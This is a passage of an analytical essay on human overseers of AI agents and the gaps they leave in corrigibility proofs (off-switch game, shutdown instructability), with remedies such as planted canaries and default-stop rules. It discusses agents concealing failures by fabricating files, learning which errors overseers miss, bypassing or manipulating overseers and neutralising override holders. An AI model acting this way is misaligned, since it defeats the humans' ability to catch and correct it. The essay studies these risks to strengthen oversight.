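Proofs that do include human error usually treat it as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people make more errors the more overseeing they do.

Their argument begins with a user who is trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent that does it. The user has to judge each request as an expert would, remember the plan and the agent's earlier actions, and foresee side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them.

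People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save effort but give people less practice, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge described. Experienced people can also rely on the agent too much, especially just outside their own area, such as when a developer works in an unfamiliar programming language.

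Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem support the claim that passive monitoring lowers situation awareness. The newer evidence on lasting damage is weaker. It includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, self-reports about attention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity is unsurprising when a machine does part of the work, and it doesn't establish that people would later be worse at catching the machine's errors.

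Much of this evidence also concerns people who delegate work to AI rather than supervise it, so a better summary might be that delegation makes people worse overseers. The difference affects which remedies would help, because regularly doing the work by hand may preserve skill but doesn't reduce approval fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People do show some signs of adapting; for example, feedback helped them catch silent code defects. But overseers of real agents often never find out what they missed, so they have less to learn from.

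Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment this good, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Corrigibility research starts from the possibility that the system's goals are wrong and nobody has noticed, which is another reason to keep oversight.

### When approvals become training data

Worn-down overseers could also affect the next version of the system. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats that approval as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues point out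 that nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever approval doesn't match the quality of the work.

A simple calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how much the overseer's quality matters. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward for each approval. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, a good action earns 1 − f on average and a harmful one earns 1 − h. The system's incentive to choose the good action is the difference, h − f.

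| Overseer | h | f | Reward for choosing the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful overseer in the first example | 80% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Yan's participants | 60% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Skitka's students | 35% | 6% | 0.29 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | About 3% | 0.11 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Suppose a confident summary raises the chance of approval by 12 percentage points, whatever the action. Overseers like Anthropic's testers would approve a good action with a plain summary 97% of the time and a harmful action with a confident summary 98.4% of the time, so training on their approvals would favour the harmful action. The careful overseer would approve the same harmful action only 32% of the time, compared with 95% for the plainly described good one, so training on that overseer's approvals would favour the good action.

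Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a potential one and don't measure it, but researchers have observed parts of it. In the Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the program clearly learned its overseers' mistakes. Other work that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that users prefer and trust models that flatter them.

A worse possibility is that the system learns which failures people tend to catch. It could then choose plans, explanations or timing that keep its bad behaviour unnoticed. The cited evidence is that some agents hide failures from users, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find. This shows concealment, but not that the agents had worked out which failures their users would miss.

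The loop is more serious the more training relies on ordinary users' approvals, but developers increasingly use feedback from other AI systems instead. Mitchell and colleagues treat this shift as a further reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting the system. It also weakens their loop, because careless approvals can't directly affect training that doesn't use them. They could still affect it indirectly if the AI system giving the feedback had learned from careless people.

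### What a declining overseer does to the proofs

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, an honest agent could fail Carey and Everitt's conditions just by being useful. Carey and Everitt's definition requires the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, so vigilance depends on how the agent behaves. They had in mind agents that threaten people, deceive them or withhold information. But months of good service could also lead an overseer to approve something that the evidence on their screen clearly counts against, and the agent would then have failed to ensure vigilance even though it deceived no one.

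This also casts doubt on the bridging assumption that an agent built with utility indifference happens to leave the human vigilant. An agent that does its task well for a long time may be the most likely to make the human less vigilant.

Soares and colleagues require an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. They were thinking of cases where the agent creates new subsystems or rewrites its code. If the ability to correct an agent includes the skill to see what is wrong with it, the agent could gradually remove that ability while every shutdown button still worked.

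### Toy models and real overseers

Defenders of the formal work can say that a toy model is supposed to leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract game that stands in for many complicated situations. They kept it as simple as they could while still getting results they expected to generalise. They also acknowledge that human decision-making is hard to model, and suggest looking for robots that behave well with a range of human policies.

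Whether this defence works depends on whether a paper's results still hold when a realistic person replaces the ideal one. The theorems of Soares and colleagues and of Orseau and Armstrong are unaffected, so the defence works for them. The main result of the off-switch game is more fragile. Leaving out human error is reasonable if a small error rate changes the result only slightly, but in Neth's hotel example an error rate of just over 1% reverses it.

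Later papers have relaxed the off-switch game's assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* lists earlier work on robots whose goals differ from the human's, other models of irrationality, repeated rounds, and penalties for asking the human questions. It then relaxes the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. These extensions are sensible, but none of them models a human who becomes less attentive after a long run of good proposals, even though this decline is one of the better-established findings about real overseers.

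Soares and colleagues worked on the agent first because they thought it unwise to build a system with an incentive to resist its creators and then rely on restraints to stop it. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, they wrote, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. On this view, better overseers are like the refrigerating element because they restrain a badly designed agent without fixing it.

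That is convincing as an argument against relying on restraint alone. But the overseer of a corrigible agent also has to notice when the agent needs correcting, even though the agent is willing to accept correction.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to work on the overseer or on the agent's compliance. If the overseer tries to stop a share h of harmful actions and the agent complies with a share c of those attempts, the share of harmful actions stopped is h × c. The next table starts with h at 13.6%, the hit rate of Anthropic's testers. The first row uses the highest of the three failure rates that Biyani and colleagues measured, and the second assumes a hypothetical agent that resists nine out of ten attempts to stop it.

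| | Harm stopped now | If the agent always complied | If the overseer caught 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent resists 3.6% of the time | 13.1% | 13.6% | 77.1% |
| Agent resists 90% of the time | 1.4% | 13.6% | 8.0% |

The numbers come from different experiments, so they only illustrate the pattern. When an agent nearly always stops when told, almost all the possible improvement is in how people oversee it, but fixing the agent helps more when it usually resists. Soares and colleagues were worried about agents that resist, and wrote that the AI systems of their time could simply be stopped and modified. Their priorities make sense for those agents, but less sense for most of the agents people use today.

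Even so, the two problems should be worked on together, because each affects the other. In the off-switch game, an agent is less willing to defer to a poor overseer, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right, people become poor overseers when the agent is very good.

### Whether the ideal overseer is the easiest case

A related defence is that researchers haven't solved even the easiest case, in which the overseer is perfect. There seems little point in testing how a design works with a tired overseer if it already fails with a perfect one.

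The claim that the problem is still open has a lot of support. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt concluded that none of the earlier proposals they examined made an agent fully "shutdown instructable", their formal version of corrigible. Their own algorithm does, but applying it directly requires knowing the human's true utility function. Anyone who knew it could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that, under the best plan, the assistant sometimes bypasses even a rational human.

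Nayebi's 2026 proofs weaken this defence. They describe an agent that always proposes an action and waits for the human's response. This design nearly solves the agent's half of the problem in theory, though it is unclear whether anyone could train an agent to behave this way reliably. The human's mistakes then become the main remaining risk, so progress on the agent makes it harder to justify postponing work on the overseer.

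A design could fail with a good overseer and work with a worse one, at least in the narrow sense that the agent doesn't interfere. With utility indifference, attentive programmers can give the agent a reason to interfere that programmers who act at random don't. In the partially observable game, the assistant may ask a better-informed human less often.

The defence is right that, in the off-switch game, a robot that won't defer to a perfect judge is unlikely to defer to a poor one. But the 2016 solution for a perfect judge in "The Off-Switch Game" gives little assurance that a robot would also defer to a person who misses most harmful actions and sometimes stops good ones.

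### An institution instead of a person

The human in these models might also represent a group or an institution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, at the extreme, their human could represent the whole human race and their robot all AI systems. A company or a regulator can have several people check the same action, and it isn't subject to fatigue as one person is.

If 16 people with the same rates as Anthropic's testers checked every action independently, and a single objection stopped the action, they would catch about 90% of harmful actions but also block about 39% of good ones. The ratio of hits to false alarms would fall from about 4.5 to 2.3. In the earlier off-switch example, the robot deferred only if this ratio was above 9.9, so it would have even less reason to defer to the group than to one person.

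Requiring two people to agree before stopping an action raises the ratio instead, to about 21. The robot would then defer, but the pair would let through 98% of the harm.

Members of real groups also don't make independent mistakes. Pairs of students in Skitka's flight experiment did no better than individuals. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* took turns on watch, but they all copied the ship's position from the same faulty source. Institutions can make individual overseers less reliable, as Uber did when it cut its test-car crews from two people to one.

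A large institution may also give only a few people the power to stop an AI system. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that pursues the welfare of a whole population, is sure that this goal is right, and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent might try to neutralise the people who can override it, and the harm to them would count for little in its calculation of total welfare. If 100 people held the override for a population of 8 billion, they would be one 80-millionth of the people it cares about. The argument applies only to agents of this kind, and it is uncertain whether any exist. But it implies that representing humanity doesn't protect an institution if a small group controls the override.

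Carey and Everitt suggest that control by a democratic process may be better than control by individual users, who might make harmful requests, but they add that a democratic process could also lead to inappropriate requests.

Institutions do have an advantage when there is more time. After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the NTSB worked out the causes and recommended changes for other ships, which no officer on watch could have done. An institution can likewise study an agent's failures over several months and retrain it or take away its permissions. That fits the broader meaning of corrigibility, which covers changing a system as well as switching it off.

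This makes the institution a reasonable stand-in for the ideal overseer when a mistake causes damage slowly and people can reverse it. It is a poor stand-in when the damage takes seconds, because whoever is on duty has to notice the problem and act before the rest of the institution knows about it.

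## Designs that expect overseers to err

Some designers accept that human overseers will miss things, and try to make misses rarer or less damaging. Almost every remedy takes somebody's time or blocks some useful work. Much of the evidence comes from airports and flight simulators, so how well it applies to AI agents is partly guesswork.

### Planting fake threats

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software makes targets more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures each screener's hit rate. Many countries require threat image projection (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below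 a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fake weapon images. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If the screeners caught every unrealistic fake, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A screener might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

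Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether the fakes help people catch real weapons. The visual search experiment described earlier, in which people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%, allows a rough estimate for AI agents. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Adding 1,000 fake harmful actions would raise the share of targets to 10%. At the experiment's miss rates, an overseer who treated real and fake ones alike would miss 16 real ones instead of 30. Reviewing the fakes would take a little over two hours at the eight seconds per decision that Yan's participants took. That seems worthwhile if any of the 14 additional harmful actions caught are serious.

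The fakes also increase false alarms along with hits, because more frequent targets mostly make people readier to raise the alarm. In the off-switch game, the extra false alarms can reduce the robot's incentive to defer, even though the overseer stops more harm.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents. They call the planted errors canaries and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's test with paid testers worked in much the same way. In real use, the software would have to block the planted command if the user approved it.

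Canaries can measure an overseer's hit rate, which approval statistics can't, but a reliable measurement takes many of them. An overseer who catches 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing that to within five percentage points either way would take about 370 canaries, or one a day for about a year. A company can pool results across its staff, but that measures the average hit rate rather than the hit rate of the overseer on duty.

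Measuring overseers also means monitoring them at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of doing the job well.

### Handing the work back

Another remedy is to let people do the task themselves from time to time. In adaptive automation, the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with a 90-minute flight simulation in which people flew by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Midway through, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes before the system resumed it.

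Before anyone took over the task by hand, all the groups were poor at catching the system's failures. Afterwards, the people who had done the task by hand caught significantly more failures than those who had not. The improvement occurred both when everyone in a group got the task back on a fixed schedule and when only the people who were monitoring badly did.

Ten minutes in 90 is about 11% of the time, a lot to give up if the machine does the job better or much faster. A programmer might do the equivalent by writing one change in nine without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice for another reason. Without it, an organisation could end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. The 1996 experiment can't show whether practice prevents this, because it lasted only 90 minutes and skills fade over months or years.

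A system that hands back work should also do so when things are calm, and preferably on tasks where a beginner's mistake is easy to undo. The officer on the *Crown Princess* took over the steering in the middle of a turn, with bad results.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who form their own view first can compare the machine's answer with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach and two similar ones on 199 people, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise it. Others saw the recommendation only if they asked for it, or only after a wait.

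These devices reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, compared with showing only the recommendation and an explanation, but they did not eliminate the problem. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would tend to remove the protection.

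An overseer can easily commit to an answer when the task is to pick an ingredient, but when an agent proposes the fortieth step of a plan, the overseer would have to redo much of the work to form a view. They can still commit to something smaller. If Grigorev had written down which resources he expected "terraform destroy" to delete, he could have checked the list against the contents of the state file. This takes a minute or two, so it makes sense for deletions and payments but not for every file the agent reads.

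### Breaks and changes of shift

Mackworth found that breaks restored his participants' performance, and European rules require airport screeners to stop or change tasks after 20 minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that the evidence for that limit is thin. They gave screeners an hour of simulated baggage screening, with one group taking a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other working straight through. Neither group's performance declined over the hour, and the breaks reduced distress but did not improve accuracy.

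An overseer's workload may matter more than the length of a session. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed screeners at an airport for four months. Hit rates held steady over longer stretches of screening when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, the screeners sped up and missed more as time went on. It might therefore be better to limit the number of prompts that someone approving an agent's actions sees in a session than to limit the number of minutes.

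Rotating overseers has a drawback for AI agents that it doesn't have for luggage screening. Each bag is a separate problem, so a new screener can start at once, but an agent's fortieth step makes sense only to someone who knows the previous thirty-nine. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, and an overseer who was replaced after 20 minutes might never get one.

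Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who checks the agent should not benefit from a quick approval. Someone like Grigorev, who runs an agent on his own project, can't arrange that the way a company can.

### Asking less often

If people stop reading because there are too many questions, the agent could ask only the ones that matter. *The Oversight Game* models how an agent and a human might learn to do this together. At each step the agent either plays (acts alone) or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts or oversees. The agent's proposed action then goes ahead in three of the four cases:

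| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't override an agent that plays. This is deliberate, because the paper studies when an agent would voluntarily submit to oversight.

In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose λ whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, c₁ whenever the agent asks, and c₂ whenever the human oversees. The designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. If one step is considered alone, and the action is unsafe with probability q, a question that the human will look into is worthwhile when

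qλ > c₁ + c₂.

The paper's grid-world experiment uses λ = 50 and 0.1 for each of the other two, so the pair should intervene whenever the risk is above 0.4%. This threshold assumes that the human always catches the danger. If the human catches it with probability h, the left-hand side becomes qhλ. The threshold then rises to about 0.7% at the 60% hit rate of Yan's participants, and to 2.9% for Anthropic's testers. A worse overseer should therefore be asked fewer questions, and more moderately risky actions go ahead without the overseer being asked.

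The paper proves that some safe pair of strategies involves the least possible oversight, and that neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. It also proves that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. This is true by definition when they share a reward, and the proof extends to some games where their rewards differ, provided that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

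Another outcome, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees, is worse but also stable. Neither the agent nor the human can improve it alone, however large λ is. If the agent started asking, the human would approve the action without checking it, and if the human started overseeing, there would be no questions to review.

A complacent overseer could push a learning agent towards not asking about risky actions. If an action has a 2% risk of a loss of 50, its expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1, while asking the human loses 0.1. If the human looks into fewer than one question in ten, the agent does better by not asking.

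In both experiments, the players found the good outcome. The first used a grid world with lava that the agent had never learned to avoid, and the human could only substitute a random safe move. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. In the second, which used office-type tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human, so the result doesn't account for the boredom a human overseer might feel.

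At those rates, an agent in the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, would ask 58 questions instead of 1,000. About a third of the questions would concern harmful actions, instead of one in fifty. That should help with both fatigue and the tendency to miss rare targets. But in Yan's results, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter about the ones they saw. The approach also works only if the agent recognises the risk, which Grigorev's agent apparently did not do when it swapped the state files.

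### A machine to help the overseer

AI systems can also check the agent's work. In Anthropic's test, the automated check caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the roughly 116 commands that the check missed, so combining the two would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if the two had failed independently, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

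The testers made these decisions without seeing the check's result. Someone who knows that a command has passed the check may review it even less carefully, much as Skitka's students missed events when their aid did not alert them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written text with help from an AI assistant. The help improved their accuracy, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Automation bias therefore does seem to extend to the assistant, at least when the assistant gives its own opinion.

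Jain and colleagues also found that combining the AI system's ratings with people's, based on the system's confidence, gave better results than using either alone. This division of work spares people the cases that the machine handles well, but it fails when the machine is confidently wrong. If one model misclassifies a harmful action as routine, another built in a similar way may make the same mistake.

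This is a reason not to count the person behind the automated check as a second full layer of protection, though it isn't an argument against the check itself. That person may be more useful investigating a sample of the check's decisions afterwards, with time to look up the context, than clicking through everything it passes.

### Treating silence as a refusal

If nobody responds to a request, the system can either carry on, which has the same effect as approving it, or stop. OpenAI, for example, has a rule that a job stops unless staff dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

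Suppose the overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% when they respond, but fails to respond 30% of the time. For 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the results are as follows:

| If nobody responds | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 11 | 34 | 56% | 3.5% |
| Stop | 17 | 328 | 86% | 33.5% |

Stopping by default catches 6 more harmful actions and blocks 294 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 49 times as much damage as a needless stop. The trade-off improves if the rule covers only alerts, as OpenAI's does, because a larger share of alerts should involve harmful actions. It also improves if a stop only pauses the work until somebody comes back.

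A robot from the off-switch game would bypass its overseer if silence meant "stop". In the earlier example, it deferred only if the overseer's hit rate was at least 9.9 times the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 16 when silence means "carry on" but 2.6 when it means "stop", even though the "stop" rule catches more harm. A default stop therefore has to work without the agent's consent, or be used with an agent that obeys regardless of its opinion of the overseer.

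Tesla added a rule of this kind to its driver-assistance system in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made alerts more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear whether the changes worked, and that US regulators had opened a new investigation into the update.

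A response also shows only that someone is there, since a driver can touch the wheel or an engineer can dismiss an alert without thinking. If each unanswered alert halts a valuable job, staff have a strong reason to dismiss alerts quickly, and the rule may replace unanswered alerts with careless approvals that are also dangerous. Mixing canaries in with the alerts would help reveal this.

### Making the agent responsible for its overseer

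Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that makes the human's vigilance a constraint on the agent's choice of policy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected task reward, but only from those that meet all three of their conditions for a shutdown instructable agent: the agent is obedient, it is cautious, and the human is certain to be formally vigilant. If some policy meets these conditions, it follows immediately that the algorithm produces such an agent. No amount of task reward can make up for a lapse by the human. Unlike the off-switch robot, this agent can't bypass a poor overseer and has to choose a policy under which that overseer remains vigilant.

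Suppose an agent has to move a database and considers four plans, with made-up numbers:

| Plan | Task reward | Chance that the overseer is vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything overnight and leave a 4,000-line log | 10 | 60% |
| Do the same, but first list everything it will delete | 9 | 90% |
| Work in office hours and explain each deletion | 6 | 99% |
| Copy the data and delete nothing | 4 | 100% |

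An ordinary agent would choose the first plan, and Carey and Everitt's agent would choose the last. Under the last plan, even a sleeping overseer counts as vigilant, because nothing happens that would call for a shutdown. With real people, the strict constraint would probably leave mostly plans like this one, which hardly need supervision. If the designer accepted a 99% chance of vigilance, the agent would choose the third plan. That seems a sensible way to treat a fallible overseer, though it gives up the guarantee that the human never loses on average.

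Besides the human's true utility function, the algorithm needs the probability that the human will lapse under each plan. An agent that can predict when its overseer will miss something could also misbehave at those moments. If there were a mistake in the constraint or in the agent's training, predictions meant to protect the overseer would help the agent evade oversight.

Even a well-meaning agent would influence the person meant to control it. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent not to manipulate its programmers, but Carey and Everitt concede that their agent might manipulate a person into being vigilant if it did enough good elsewhere to outweigh the harm. For example, it could invent a security scare to keep its overseer alert.

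Airport screeners are also deceived many times a day, but they know that fake weapons are part of the job, and the airport decides when to use them. Consent and who is in charge seem to be the important differences. Carey and Everitt's constraint treats a list of planned deletions and an invented scare alike if they produce the same vigilance, even though the list helps people judge for themselves and the scare works by misleading them. It would be safer for the employer to run the canaries and breaks, and to keep the results where the agent can't read them.

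Their definition also applies to a particular agent paired with a particular human. An agent that keeps one overseer vigilant may not keep another vigilant, so a company that rotates its overseers would have to establish the result for each of them.

### One agent for many kinds of people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for robots that behave well with a range of human policies. Others have partly done this. Milli and colleagues found a robot whose behaviour doesn't depend on its estimate of the human's error rate, though the result holds only for people whose errors follow the standard formula. Carey and Everitt's model of the shutdown problem allows any human policy, but their proof of benefit covers only people who never miss a needed shutdown.

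One natural reading of behaving well with everyone is that the robot should prepare for the worst overseer it might have. In the off-switch example where 1% of actions are harmful, suppose the robot knows only that its overseer stops between 50% and 90% of harmful actions and between 2% and 6% of good ones. The best such overseer is 45 times as likely to stop a harmful action as a good one, well above the 9.9 times required for the robot to defer. The worst is only 8.3 times as likely, so a robot that plans for the worst case acts without deferring, whoever its overseer is.

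Caution about people thus makes this robot less corrigible. Nayebi's agent instead always proposes and waits, deferring to every overseer, including those who judge badly, and leaving them to bear the consequences of their mistakes. Deference seems preferable for a system whose goals might be wrong, because its estimate of who judges badly might be wrong too. But deference doesn't improve the overseers' judgment, so it needs the other remedies as well.

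### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on those systems. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and border control, but would not normally include a coding agent that someone uses on their own website.

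Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on the evidence so far, since explaining the bias to students in the flight experiments only partly helped. The article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which a regulator could read as demanding more than awareness. But it sets no hit rate for overseers and doesn't require anyone to measure one.

The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate confirmation is useful because pairs of students who worked side by side did no better than individuals.

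None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 a few days before it was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its wording has not changed.

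The regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It replaced a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to support their learning, without requiring any particular level of knowledge. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
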